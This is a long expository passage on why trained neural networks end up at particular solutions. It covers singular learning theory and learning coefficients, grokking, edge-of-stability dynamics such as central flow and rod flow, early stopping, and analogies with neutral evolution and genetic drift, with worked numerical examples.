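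Watanabe's theory also covers generalization. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) explains that if the model can represent the true source of the data exactly, the expected error of the posterior's averaged prediction on new data is about λ/n. The posterior therefore concentrates on the solutions for which this formula gives the lowest error. The formula assumes that the new data come from the same source as the training data, so, as Levine points out, the favored solution could still be a shortcut that matches the intended rule on familiar inputs but fails on others.

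### Flatness and the choice of coordinates

Degeneracy resembles flatness, which researchers have long associated with good generalization. They often measure flatness by sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss, but sharpness depends on how the weights are scaled. Suppose a ReLU unit has incoming weight w1 and outgoing weight w2, and the only training example has input 1 and target 1. At any perfect fit, the sharpness is 2(w1² + w2²). The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function, but the sharpness is 4 at the first setting and about 200 at the second.

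*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) proved that such rescaling can make almost any minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer arbitrarily sharp without changing the function. It also showed that all minima with nonzero weights in both layers are equally flat if flatness is measured by the volume of the connected region of nearly constant loss around a minimum. This volume is infinite for every such minimum because the region extends along all the rescaled copies.

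The local learning coefficient avoids both problems. It depends only on a small neighborhood of a solution, and in the example it is 1/2 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). Lau and colleagues proved that it does not change under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates. Such a change stretches or shrinks small volumes by a finite factor, which affects c but not λ. But c also affects the odds when n is finite, so λ alone does not determine which solution a Bayesian learner will prefer on a real data set.

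Rescaling can still affect training. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) describes rescaling a network's weights during a run. This abruptly increased sharpness, and the steep slopes made the network lose its perfect fit, but it soon returned to almost the same function. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports that both sharp and flat solutions can generalize perfectly on synthetic tasks.

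Nobody can calculate the coefficient for most networks, so Lau and colleagues estimate it. They move the weights at random near a solution, with a pull back toward it, and multiply the average rise in loss by n/log n. The estimates were accurate for deep linear networks of up to 100 million weights, whose true coefficients are known. In an image classifier, higher learning rates, smaller mini-batches and more momentum each led to lower estimates and better test accuracy. Training loss reached zero in most of these runs, so the coefficient reflects a difference between the solutions that the loss does not.

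### Steering the choice between two rules

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) tried to control which solution training selects by changing the coefficients. They used the parentheses task, in which a counting rule and a nesting rule both fit the training data. From 30 trained networks, they estimated how much each training string raised each rule's coefficient, and two kinds of string stood out. "Almost nested" strings, such as `(())))`, are properly nested except for two extra closing parentheses at the end. "Almost equal" strings, such as `)())()`, have two parentheses too many of one type, and closings lead the running count for more of the string than openings do. Both rules label all these strings false, so adding them to the training set does not make either rule fit better than the other.

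Wang and Murfet then trained 100 new networks on each of three data sets, using ten seeds and ten orders of the examples. They measured nesting accuracy, the share of disputed strings that a network labeled according to the nesting rule.

| Training data | Mean nesting accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With more almost nested strings | 0.004 |
| With more almost equal strings | 0.497 |

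With more almost nested strings, all 100 networks learned to count. As Wang and Murfet had planned, the estimated coefficient had risen for networks that used nesting and barely changed for those that counted. They had expected the almost equal strings to raise the coefficient of counting, but these strings lowered both coefficients. The coefficient of nesting fell more, which still shifted the difference between them in favor of nesting. They suggest that their method, which assumes tiny changes to the data, may be unreliable for changes this large.

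The result is good evidence that differences in the coefficient can predict which way selection will shift, but weaker evidence that the coefficient causes the shift, because the extra strings also change the slopes at every step of training, including early steps when the network follows neither rule. The mixed outcomes on the original data are also hard to reconcile with a simple Bayesian account. With the original study's 200,000 training strings, a gap of 1 between the coefficients would give odds of 200,000 to 1. If training sampled the posterior, outcomes would be mixed only if the coefficients were almost equal or the constants offset the gap.

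### Grokking

Sometimes a single training run moves from one solution to another with a similar training loss. In grokking, a network fits its training data early but does badly on test data, then improves sharply on test data after much more training. By that point the training loss could fall only slightly further, so grokking shows training selecting between solutions over time.

*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) attributes the delay between fitting the training data and generalizing to a shift from the lazy regime to the rich one. The network generalizes only once its features change. The main example is a two-layer network that learns the square of a weighted sum of D inputs. It needs on the order of D² examples to generalize with fixed features, but only on the order of D if it learns features. With 100 inputs and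 1,000 examples, the network can therefore fit the training data in the lazy regime without generalizing, and can still generalize later by learning features.

Kumar and colleagues tested this account by multiplying the network's output by a constant. A large constant, which makes training lazier, lengthened the delay, and a small one removed it. Adjusting the constant also eliminated grokking in a transformer trained on modular addition. Kumar and colleagues produced grokking without weight decay in networks whose weights grew, although other researchers had attributed it to weight decay and shrinking weights.

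*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes a similar pattern, in which training converges quickly to the lazy solution and then moves slowly toward the rich one. In its account, weight decay can trigger or speed up the second phase. When it does, the full objective helps explain that phase, because weight decay ranks solutions that have the same training loss.

In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) separate two questions: which basin, or region around a solution, a Bayesian learner would prefer, and when training moves there. They trained networks of 1,024 hidden units on addition modulo 53, with 100 seeds. After the networks had fitted the training data, the estimated learning coefficient rose to a peak, then fell as validation accuracy climbed and training accuracy stayed flat. Estimated total curvature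 followed the same course until the networks generalized, but then rose while the coefficient kept falling.

Cullen and colleagues' formulas support this picture less well than their measurements do. For these networks, the formula for memorizing solutions gives a coefficient of at most 27,136, and the formula for generalizing solutions gives 80,896, although the generalizing solutions should have the lower coefficient. Cullen and colleagues note that the second value falls if the solution uses fewer units, but it would fall below 27,136 only if the solution used 343 or fewer of the 1,024. The memorizing formula also holds the first layer fixed, so the two formulas count different sets of weights. For one trained network, estimates from the same sampling method differed by orders of magnitude when the method's settings changed, so only comparisons at the same settings mean much.

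Knowing which basin training prefers is not enough to predict how long it will take to get there. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53, of which 168 grokked. The time they took to grok varied with the change in free energy in the expected direction, but the fit was poor. A second test, on a different toy model, was inconclusive. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) reports that generalizing solutions occupy far more of weight space than memorizing ones, with no large-scale barrier between them, yet ordinary training stays at memorizing solutions for a long time. It attributes the delay to weak slopes, which move the weights slowly once the loss is low.

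The lazy-to-rich account is more useful for explaining the delay, because an engineer can use it to lengthen or remove the delay. The basin account may explain why a long enough run ends at a solution that generalizes. The two accounts are compatible, and *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) lists other candidates, including a comparison with the slow relaxation of glass.

### Gradient descent is not Bayesian learning

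The main objection to this account is that Watanabe's theorems concern the Bayesian posterior, which stochastic gradient descent does not compute. Levine says the theory is exact for Bayesian learning but does not apply directly to stochastic gradient descent, and he lists the connection among his open problems. Wang and Murfet call the correspondence a hypothesis. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models, but its connection to stochastic gradient descent as a conjecture.

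The loss w1²w2⁴ is zero on both axes. Away from the origin, the learning coefficient is 1/2 where w1 = 0 and 1/4 where w2 = 0, so with enough data the posterior concentrates near the line w2 = 0. But gradient descent that starts at (0, 1) never moves, because the gradient is zero there.

Adding random noise to every step changes this, because the noise keeps pushing w1 away from zero. The loss then slopes toward smaller values of w2, so the weights move toward the crossing. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) studies this process for a wide class of losses. Larsson's results suggest that noisy descent moves along the zero-loss set to more and more degenerate parts and gets trapped there. He has not proved that the process converges to this limit, and his methods do not cover networks with ReLU units.

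His noise is also equally strong in all directions and never stops, whereas mini-batch noise vanishes at perfect fits, which are the solutions we want to compare. Language models never reach a perfect fit, so their noise persists, but it is stronger in some directions than in others.

Even with the right kind of noise, the result depends on training time. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) points out that it can depend on the order in which we take two limits, zero noise and infinite time. If we remove the noise first and then train forever, we get the endpoint of gradient flow, which is (0, 1) when training starts at (0, 1). If we train forever with noise and then reduce the noise to zero, we get the limit of the posterior. A real run has finite noise and finite time, so it may not match either.

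Some researchers do not assume that training samples the whole posterior. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes an approach that treats small neighborhoods along the training path as the competing solutions. This approach can measure the solutions a run visits, but it does not explain why the run visited them.

### Whether minimizing free energy is adaptationist

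Free energy combines a loss term, which measures how well a solution fits the data, with a term that depends on the solution's degeneracy. The adaptationist could treat free energy as the true objective and call the more degenerate of two solutions with equal loss the better one. This gives the right prediction for a Bayesian learner, but the more degenerate solution fits the data no more closely than the other.

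A Bayesian learner with a flat prior weights each setting by its fit alone, so a setting with many good neighbors gets no more weight than an equally good setting with few. Removing the neighbors would lower the region's odds but not the setting's weight relative to other equally good settings. In Sober's terms, there is selection for fit and selection of degenerate regions. These regions are more probable because they contain more settings that fit, much as "or" was the more likely result in the two-input network because more settings computed it. Free fitness, a quantity from population genetics, similarly combines fitness with a count.

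The adaptationist can correctly answer that neighbors matter because they also fit well, which keeps a degenerate solution's loss lower when noise disturbs it. We can calculate how much this contributes. Cullen and colleagues write the free energy as n times the average loss under the posterior, plus a term for how far the posterior has moved from the prior. For the losses w² and w⁴, n times the average loss is 1/2 and 1/4 respectively, so better fit accounts for 0.25 of the difference in free energy. At n = 10,000, the whole difference is the logarithm of 10.2, or 2.33. The other 2.08 comes from the number of settings that fit, and it grows with n while the 0.25 stays fixed, so the preference at equal loss is mostly non-adaptive.

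Free energy also meets only some of the conditions for a hidden objective. The learning coefficient depends on the source of the data, so it is not a fixed penalty on the weights, though it could in principle be calculated before training. Solutions with the same coefficient, such as those along the line w1 + w2 = 2, remain tied, and the prior or the starting weights must determine which one training selects. Wang and Murfet's experiment comes closest to the test by intervention, though only one of their two changes to the data worked through the predicted mechanism.

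## When training never settles at an optimum

When we explain a trained network as the optimum of its loss, or of a fuller objective such as the free energy, we assume that training reached an optimum, but often it doesn't. With a large learning rate, gradient descent can bounce across a valley of the loss surface for most of a run. With mini-batches, the weights can keep moving long after the loss has leveled off. And many runs stop while the loss is still falling.

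### The edge of stability

Near a minimum, the loss along one direction is roughly Se²/2, where e is the distance from the minimum and S is the curvature. The slope is Se, so one step of gradient descent gives

new e = (1 − ηS) × old e

In a quadratic valley, each gradient descent step multiplies the displacement from the minimum by 1 − ηS, where η is the learning rate and S is the curvature. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a curvature of 150, this factor is −0.5, so each step crosses to the other side of the valley and halves the distance to the minimum. With a curvature of 250, the factor is −1.5, and the distance grows by half at every step. The steps shrink the distance when S is below 2/η, which is 200 here, and increase it when S is above that value. When there are many directions, the sharpness (the largest curvature) determines whether the steps diverge.

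Standard theory therefore assumes that the sharpness stays below 2/η, but in neural networks it often doesn't. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, trained an image classifier at a learning rate of 0.01, using all the data at every step. The sharpness rose for about 2,900 steps until it passed 2/η = 200. The weights then swung back and forth along the sharpest direction, more and more widely, and the loss went up. But then the sharpness dropped below 200, the swings shrank, and the cycle began again. For the rest of training, the sharpness hovered around 200, while the loss fluctuated over short periods but declined over long ones.

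Researchers call this regime the edge of stability. It appears in many kinds of network, though Cohen and colleagues do not explain why the sharpness rises.

### Self-stabilization

The sharpness falls because of the bouncing itself, a mechanism known as self-stabilization. A loss with two weights, x and y, shows how it works:

L = yx²/2 + (y − 220)²/2000

The curvature in the x direction is y. For positive y, the lowest loss is zero, at x = 0 and y = 220. With a learning rate of 0.01, gradient descent cannot stay near that point. The curvature there exceeds the stability limit of 200, so any small error in x grows by 20% per step.

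The slope with respect to y is x²/2 + (y − 220)/1000. The first term is positive on both sides of the valley, so bouncing in x always pushes y down, toward lower curvature. The second term pulls y up toward 220. At y = 200 and x = ±0.2, the two terms cancel exactly and x changes sign at every step, so the run bounces between two points forever at a loss of 4.2, although a solution with zero loss exists.

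The same thing happens in a network. If the weights are displaced by x from the center w of the bouncing, along the sharpest direction u, the gradient is approximately

∇L(w) + xS u + (x²/2)∇S(w)

where ∇ stands for the list of slopes. The middle term changes sign with x and causes the bouncing. The last term does not change sign, so every step also moves the weights toward lower sharpness. Standard analyses leave it out because they approximate the loss by a quadratic function, whose curvature is constant.

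### Central flow

The exact bouncing path is hard to analyze, so Cohen and colleagues derived an equation for its average over time, which they call the central flow. When only one direction has reached the limit, it is

dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + (σ²/2)∇S(w)]

where one unit of t is one training step and σ² is the average squared size of the swings. Below the limit, σ² is zero and the equation reduces to gradient flow. At the limit, if gradient flow would raise the sharpness further, σ² takes the one value that prevents this:

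σ² = −2(∇S · ∇L)/|∇S|²

In the example, at x = 0 and y = 200, the slope of the sharpness with respect to y is 1 and the slope of the loss is −0.02. This gives σ² = 0.04, which matches swings of 0.2. The smoothed training loss is the loss on the averaged path plus σ²/η, here 0.2 + 4, so most of it comes from the bouncing rather than the position of the center.

The central flow closely followed the averaged weights of six kinds of network, including image classifiers and transformers. Barrett and Dherin's penalty for finite steps improved slightly on gradient flow below the stability limit but failed at the edge of stability. The central flow was derived informally and covers only training on all the data at once. It becomes less accurate at very large learning rates, and often for ReLU networks and for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models.

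Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, derived the central flow in another way, by separating three time scales. The weights jump from one side of a center to the other at every step, the size of these swings rises and falls over a longer cycle, and the center drifts more slowly still. This derivation is also not a rigorous proof, but the separation helps explain how the central flow relates to two newer models.

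### Rod flow and edge flow

In *Rod Flow*, Regis and Chewi (2026) treat two consecutive settings of the weights as the ends of a rod. The midpoint follows the average of the slopes at the two ends. A second equation describes how the rod lengthens or shrinks. The limit of 2/η follows from this equation, whereas the central flow assumes the limit.

One rod flow example uses the loss L = Sw²/2 − Qw⁴/4, with S = 250 and Q = 5,000. The curvature, or sharpness, at the local minimum w = 0 is 250. This exceeds the stability limit of 200 for a learning rate of 0.01, so small swings around zero grow. Farther out, the slope increases less than in proportion to the distance from zero, and rod flow predicts lasting swings between 0.1 and −0.1. Gradient descent does the same, since the slope at 0.1 is 20 and a step of 0.2 lands at −0.1. The swings are centered on the minimum, but the weight never lands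 there. The central flow does not cover this case because it keeps the sharpness at the center at or below 200.

Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, uses separate equations for the center, the direction and the size of the swings. The size x changes according to

dx/dt = (S − 2/η)x

where one training step takes a time η. If the sharpness is 210 and the limit is 200, the swings grow by about 10% per step, so they need about 70 steps to become a thousand times larger. Meanwhile the sharpness keeps rising. Edge flow therefore predicts that the sharpness overshoots the limit and then oscillates around it with shrinking swings, as it does in real runs. The central flow misses the overshoot and the accompanying spikes in the loss, because it stops the sharpness exactly at the limit. Marion also points out that the original rod flow failed to reproduce self-stabilization at this stage.

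*Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) corrects this fault and shows how rod flow and central flow are related. Rod flow averages only over the change of sides at every step, so it still contains the longer cycle, in which high sharpness makes the swings grow and large swings reduce the sharpness, much as prey and predator populations affect each other. The central flow averages over that cycle as well, and its σ² is the average squared swing over one cycle.

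When two directions have reached the limit, the rod turns back and forth between them, while the central flow includes both at once. Averaged over 250 steps in one such run, the rod's swings nearly matched those of the central flow. In tests on three small image classifiers, all the models stayed more than ten times closer to the center of the bouncing than gradient flow did. Rod flow was the most accurate for two of the networks, and the central flow was narrowly the most accurate for the third. The models differ mainly in how they describe the swings and the onset of the bouncing, while their long-term paths are largely the same.

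The same paper extends both models to Adam. With a common momentum setting, the limit rises from 2/η to 38/η and applies to a sharpness that accounts for Adam's rescaling of the slopes.

### Weights that move while the loss is steady

Mini-batches add random noise to every step, which can also keep the weights moving. When ResNet-101, a large image classifier, trains on ImageNet photographs at a fixed learning rate, its loss levels off but the slopes of the full loss stay large. In one run of 300 passes through the data, there was no clear progress after about the first 50. A transformer trained on text behaved similarly. Lowering the learning rate can make the loss fall again, which could not happen if the weights had settled at a minimum.

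The slopes do approach zero on CIFAR-10, a smaller set of photographs that a ResNet can fit almost perfectly. The continuing motion is therefore most relevant to networks that cannot fit all their data, such as large language models.

An invariant measure can describe this kind of motion. It is a probability distribution over the weights, and a training step leaves the distribution unchanged. In the quartic example, it assigns probability one half to each of the weights 0.1 and −0.1. The weight moves at every step, but the distribution and the average loss stay the same.

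For a broad class of networks trained with weight decay, the average change in loss per step provably approaches zero, even if the slopes do not. This result is weak because the average change over n steps is the total change divided by n, which must approach zero as n grows if the loss stays bounded. It does not imply that the loss is low, or even that it converges.

The starting weights can also continue to matter. According to *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (2022), we should not expect two runs from different starting points to have the same time averages. But some properties of the learned function may have the same long-run distribution wherever training starts, even if the weights do not. The starting weights may therefore explain some features of the network but not others.

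The distribution of the weights can be steady without resembling the equilibrium of a physical system, in which every movement is as common as its reverse. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes how stochastic gradient descent can settle into a steady state with persistent currents. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) links such currents, in which the weights circle critical points, to degenerate minima and to noise that is stronger in some directions than in others.

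Suppose training visits three settings in the repeating order A, B, C. It spends a third of its time at each, so the distribution over settings is steady. The order A, C, B gives the same distribution. We could define an objective that is lower for settings that training visits more often, but it would be the same for both cycles, so it could not explain why training follows one rather than the other.

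### Stopping before the minimum

Many runs end before the weights reach either a minimum or a steady state. The effect of stopping is easiest to calculate for a linear model w1x1 + w2x2 whose right answers are x1 + x2. Suppose the two inputs are uncorrelated and have mean squares of 5 and 0.1. With half the mean squared error as the loss,

L = [5(w1 − 1)² + 0.1(w2 − 1)²]/2

Gradient flow from zero learns each weight separately. By time t, it has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−st) of the weight's right value, where the strength s is 5 for the first weight and 0.1 for the second. At t = 1 the weights are 0.99 and 0.10. The loss has fallen by 98%, from 2.55 to 0.041, although the second weight is still far from its right value. By t = 30 the second weight reaches 0.95.

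This loss has only one minimum, at (1, 1), so a finished run could end only there. A run that stops at t = 1 reaches (0.99, 0.10), where the loss is 0.041, but other solutions have the same loss, including (0.87, 1.00) and (1.00, 1.91). On the new input (0, 1), these three solutions output 0.10, 1.00 and 1.91, respectively.

Stopping has the same effect in larger networks. Requiring the loss to equal a particular value above the minimum typically imposes only one condition on the weights. In the earlier example of a network with a million weights, the set of weights with that loss typically has 999,999 dimensions, compared with 900,000 for the zero-loss set.

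Developers of large language models usually stop training while the training loss is still well above the lowest they could reach, often when a run has used its planned compute. Many more solutions have this final loss than have the lowest one, so the loss value explains even less about which solution training selects.

An adaptationist can correctly explain the order of learning in this model by saying that the first weight got ahead because correcting it lowered the loss faster. But the speed also depends on how the programmer writes the weights, as in the earlier example with 2u. Writing the second weight as 10u multiplies its strength by 10², from 0.1 to 10. Training then fits the second input's effect before the first's, although each error adds as much to the loss as before. The explanation therefore has to include the form of the network and the stopping time, as well as how much each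 correction improves the fit.

### Descent under a sharpness constraint

When training does not settle, we have to explain something other than which optimum it reached. At the edge of stability, we can explain the average path of the weights and their swings around it. If the weights keep moving, we can explain their distribution over time. If a run ends early, we can explain why it had reached that point when it stopped. None of these explanations requires the weights to be at an optimum of the training loss.

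The adaptationist can use the central flow to give a good reply about the first case. The central flow is equivalent to gradient flow without any part of the motion that would take the sharpness above 2/η. Cohen and colleagues proved that the loss never rises along this path. The bouncing is then a disturbance around steady descent, and the result can be the best fit that the constraint allows. In the example with y, a run whose averaged path starts at y = 150 climbs to y = 200, which has the lowest loss within the limit. Biologists routinely explain traits as optimal under constraints, and Bialek's standard for such claims requires only that we identify what is optimized and what limits it.

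This reply gives the loss a role again, but the limit does not depend on fit. The loss is lower at y = 220 than at y = 200, so it cannot explain why training stays at 200. The learning rate can explain this, because halving it to 0.005 raises the limit to 400, and gradient descent can then settle at 220.

The constraint also does not determine which of the solutions it allows training will reach. In the first two-weight network, with the loss (w1 + w2 − 2)², the sharpness is 4 everywhere, so the constraint excludes no solutions at any learning rate below 0.5. The starting weights still determine whether training ends at (1, 1) or (2.5, −0.5).

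In Barrett and Dherin's model abx, every point with ab = 1 fits perfectly. With half the squared error as the loss, the sharpness at a perfect fit is a² + b². Training with infinitely small steps from (2, 0) ends at (2.06, 0.49), where the sharpness is about 4.5. At a learning rate of 0.5, gradient descent cannot settle there because the sharpness limit is 4. It moves from (2, 0) to (2, 1), (1.5, 0) and (1.5, 0.75), and ends near (1.46, 0.68), where the sharpness is 2.6. A run from (0, 2) ends near (0.68, 1.46). The limit explains why neither run ended at (2.06, 0.49), but not why the first run ended at (1.46, 0.68) rather than (0.68, 1.46), since both points have the same loss and sharpness.

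Loss reduction can explain more when solutions are only nearly tied. Berthier considers a loss g + εh with very small ε, so the minimizers of g are almost equally good. In the limit, the slow motion is descent on h among the minimizers of g whose sharpness is at most 2/η. A tiny difference in loss can therefore steer training over a long enough time. But if h has the same value at all of these minimizers, this account gives no reason for training to reach one rather than another.

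One could also look for an objective that includes the bouncing itself. Regis and Chewi build their unified account on a function of two consecutive settings, w and v, that Litman introduced in 2026:

L(w) + L(v) − |w − v|²/(2η)

This function's slopes are all zero exactly where gradient descent either rests or alternates between two points. But the stable cycle in the quartic example, between 0.1 and −0.1, does not minimize the function, because its value there is 0.25, compared with 0 for resting at zero. The cycle is a minimum with respect to the midpoint of the two points and a maximum with respect to the distance between them, so calling it an optimum would be misleading.

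The reply also does not yet cover ordinary mini-batch training. Cohen and colleagues consider it unclear whether any deterministic equation describes a path that stochastic gradient descent oscillates around. Even where the constrained description holds, a run that stops early may not have reached the constrained optimum, so explaining its final weights still requires the starting point, the path and the number of steps.

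## Neutral evolution and drift as a model

Evolutionary biology has a mathematical theory of how one of several equally fit variants replaces the others by chance. If chance worked the same way in training, the theory could help explain which of several equally good solutions a run reaches.

### Kimura's neutral theory

In *Evolutionary Rate at the Molecular Level* (1968), the geneticist Motoo Kimura argued that most of the mutations that spread through a species must be neutral or nearly so. He compared the proteins of different species and estimated that a chain of 100 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, undergoes one replacement about every 28 million years. A mammal's DNA is long enough to encode about 13 million such chains, so a new DNA letter must spread through the species about every two years. If all these letters had spread because they were useful, individuals without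 them would have had to die or leave fewer offspring, and Kimura calculated that no mammal could survive so many replacements at once.

*The neutral theory of molecular evolution* (Kimura, 1991) uses "neutral" to mean selectively equivalent, not useless. For example, the DNA triplets GCA and GCG both encode the amino acid alanine. If a protein needs alanine at a certain position, losing it would be harmful, but a mutation from GCA to GCG would leave the protein unchanged. The triplet contributes to fitness, but fitness does not explain why it is GCA rather than GCG.

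Neutral variants still spread, because some individuals happen to leave more offspring than others. Biologists call the resulting random change in the frequency of variants genetic drift, and they say that a variant is fixed when every copy of the gene in the population carries it. The rate of fixation follows from a short calculation:

1. A population of N individuals with two copies of each gene has 2N copies. If each copy mutates at rate u per generation, 2Nu new mutations arise per generation.
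2. If we wait long enough, all copies of the gene will descend from just one of today's 2N copies. When the variants are neutral, each copy is equally likely to be that ancestor, so a new mutation has a chance of 1/(2N) of becoming fixed.
3. The rate of substitution is therefore 2Nu × 1/(2N) = u.

Population size does not affect the average rate at which neutral mutations become fixed. If the neutral mutation rate u is one in a million per generation, a population of 1,000 and a population of a million both fix one neutral mutation per million generations on average. The larger population produces 1,000 times as many mutations, but each is 1,000 times less likely to become fixed.

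The result predicts how often replacements occur, but not which ones occur. Two new neutral mutations have the same chance of fixation under drift, so only the actual history of births and deaths can explain why one spread rather than the other.

### Small differences that act as ties

Few mutations are exactly neutral. The geneticist Tomoko Ohta extended the theory to mutations with small, mostly harmful effects. How well selection works on such mutations depends on the balance between their effect on fitness and the strength of drift (*GC-biased gene conversion conceals the prediction of the nearly neutral theory*).

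Kim (2022), in *Evolution as Explanation*, gives a formula for this balance. Suppose variant A has a fitness advantage s over variant a, and mutation turns a into A m times as often as it turns A into a. The long-run odds of finding A rather than a are

odds = m × e^(2Nₑs)

Here Nₑ is the effective population size, the size of an idealized population in which drift would be equally strong. It is at least 100 million for bacteria and similar organisms, and between 10,000 and 100,000 for vertebrates. If s is one in a million, the exponential factor is 1.02 for a vertebrate with an Nₑ of 10,000, but about 10⁸⁷ for a bacterium with an Nₑ of 100 million. The same fitness difference therefore has almost no effect on which variant the vertebrate has, but almost guarantees that the bacterium has the better one. If mutation toward A, the better variant, is ten times rarer than mutation away from it,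 the vertebrate will have the worse variant about ten times as often as the better one.

Near-ties in training loss can also be ties in practice, but for plain gradient descent the deciding factor is time rather than noise. Suppose we add a tiny term to the two-weight loss:

L = (w1 + w2 − 2)² + 0.000001 × (w1 − w2)²

The weights (1, 1) now have the single lowest loss, but the loss at (2.5, −0.5) is only 0.000009 higher. At a learning rate of 0.1, each step shrinks w1 − w2 by 0.00004%. The difference falls by only 0.4% after 10,000 steps, and halving it takes about 1.7 million. The starting weights therefore explain the outcome of a training run unless it is very long, in which case the loss does.

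### Neutrality as a null hypothesis

Biologists also use the neutral theory as a null hypothesis. They calculate what mutation and drift alone would produce, and infer selection only if the data differ from that. In 1987 Richard Hudson, Martin Kreitman and Montserrat Aguadé devised such a test. Under neutrality, a gene's mutation rate determines both how fast it diverges between two species and how much it varies within each. Genes that differ more between the species should therefore vary proportionally more within them, and a gene that departs from this proportion is evidence of selection.

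A null hypothesis is useful because, as Kim points out, one can always propose a goal that a feature serves, or say that nobody has found the goal yet. The equivalent precaution for networks is to repeat training with different seeds before explaining a feature by its function. In Li and colleagues' parentheses experiment, changing the seed could change accuracy on the disputed strings by over 90 percentage points. If someone trained one network of each of two designs and found a gap that large, it would therefore not be evidence that the design mattered.

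Rejecting drift as the null hypothesis does not establish an adaptationist explanation. Every one-layer network that Li and colleagues trained with weight decay learned to count, which is far too consistent to be due to chance differences between random seeds. But the nesting rule fits the training labels just as well, so fit to the labels cannot explain why the networks learned to count. The consistency may come from a bias toward solutions that training can easily reach.

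### Where training gets its randomness

Drift acts in every generation, but the random starting weights act only once, so they more closely resemble a founder effect, in which a few individuals start a new population and their chance traits persist in their descendants. Kimura thought biologists overestimated founder effects and underestimated drift. He compared these biologists to someone who explains deep valleys by a great flood but rejects slow erosion by water. In the two-weight network, however, the starting weights do explain the outcome, because no later step changes w1 − w2.

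The order of the data adds randomness to training, but this mini-batch noise vanishes once the model fits the data perfectly. Chance can therefore influence which zero-loss solution a run reaches, but it does not move the run from that solution to another.

In *Towards a Theory of Evolution as Multilevel Learning*, Vanchurin, Wolf and colleagues (2021) propose a closer match by describing evolution itself as a learning process. They divide the trainable variables into three groups by how steeply the loss curves. Changing the effectively constant variables raises the loss sharply, changing the adaptable ones raises it a little, and changing the neutral ones leaves it the same. They treat change in the neutral directions as fully random, which would make it drift, but gradient descent at a perfect fit does not move in those directions at all.

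### Noise in the labels

Noise persists at a perfect fit if the training answers are noisy. Suppose a program trains Barrett and Dherin's model abx on one example that maps 1 to 1, but randomly replaces the answer with 0.9 or 1.1 at each step. If the loss is half the squared error, each step of gradient descent still multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²e², where e is now the noisy answer minus the output.

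Without noise, e goes to zero and a² − b² stops changing, but noise keeps pushing e back to values around 0.1 or −0.1. Because the formula contains only e², every step brings the two weights closer in size, whatever the sign of e. At a learning rate of 0.1, a² − b² halves about every 6,000 steps. A run that starts at the perfect fit (2.06, 0.49) passes near (1.55, 0.64) after the first halving and continues toward (1, 1). The sharpness, which is a² + b² at a perfect fit, falls from 4.5 toward 2, the lowest value any perfect fit can have.

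Under neutral drift, a² − b² would be as likely to grow as to shrink. Here, however, random noise moves the model toward flatter solutions. Guy Blanc and colleagues, Alex Damian and colleagues, and Zhiyuan Li, Tianhao Wang and Sanjeev Arora have proved versions of this result for much broader classes of models.

Label noise does not always have this effect. In the original two-weight network, a wrong label moves both weights by the same amount, so w1 − w2 stays fixed however noisy the labels are. Pure drift describes neither model, because the previous one moves steadily in one direction along its perfect fits and the two-weight network does not move along them.

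### Looking for drift in the weights

In *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training*, Danovski, Soriano and Lacasa (2024) looked for neutral drift directly. They trained a network with 83 weights to identify three species of iris from four measurements of each flower. They repeated the training from starting weights that differed by at most one hundred-millionth. The loss curves coincided, but the weights tended to move apart in the long run. Shrinking the initial differences further did not prevent this.

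Drift was a plausible explanation because setting a single weight to zero after training often barely changed the loss. This suggested that many directions were flat and that the weights might be drifting randomly along them. Danovski and colleagues tested this by comparing each weight's final distance from its starting value with the total distance it had traveled. In a random walk, the two differ greatly because most steps cancel. After 10,000 equal steps in random directions, a walker is typically about 100 steps from the start.

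They found no weights that had traveled far but ended close to where they began. Displacement rose in proportion to distance traveled, as it does when something moves steadily in one direction, so they judged that "naive neutral drift is an unlikely explanation". They think it more plausible that the weights keep growing, as Soudry and colleagues proved happens in linear classifiers.

The result is limited evidence about ordinary training because Danovski and colleagues used all the data at every step, so the updates had no randomness that could drive a random walk. The test does show that weights can separate at equal loss without drift. Finding out whether mini-batch noise causes drift in large networks that never fit their data perfectly would require the same measurement on such networks.

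### One network instead of a population

The most obvious difference from biology is that training changes a single network. There are no 2N copies for a variant to spread through, so nothing in training corresponds to Kimura's calculation.

This difference matters less when mutations are rare. *From genotypes to organisms* (Manrubia, Cuesta and colleagues, 2020), a review of how genes map to traits, explains that each new mutation then usually disappears or spreads to the whole population before the next one arises. Nearly all individuals therefore have the same genotype (the full genetic sequence) at any time, and the population moves through the space of genotypes like a single walker. If all the viable genotypes are equally fit, the population visits each of them equally often in the long run.

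The other main difference is that gradient descent follows the slope of the loss, while mutations are random. Whitelam and colleagues proved that small random mutations are equivalent to noisy gradient descent, which partly answers both objections. Their rule accepts a mutation that raises the loss by ΔL with probability e^(−βΔL), where β acts like the effective population size in the nearly neutral theory. With β = 10,000, the rule accepts a rise of 0.00001 about 90% of the time, almost as often as it accepts no change, but a rise of 0.001 only about once in 22,000 tries.

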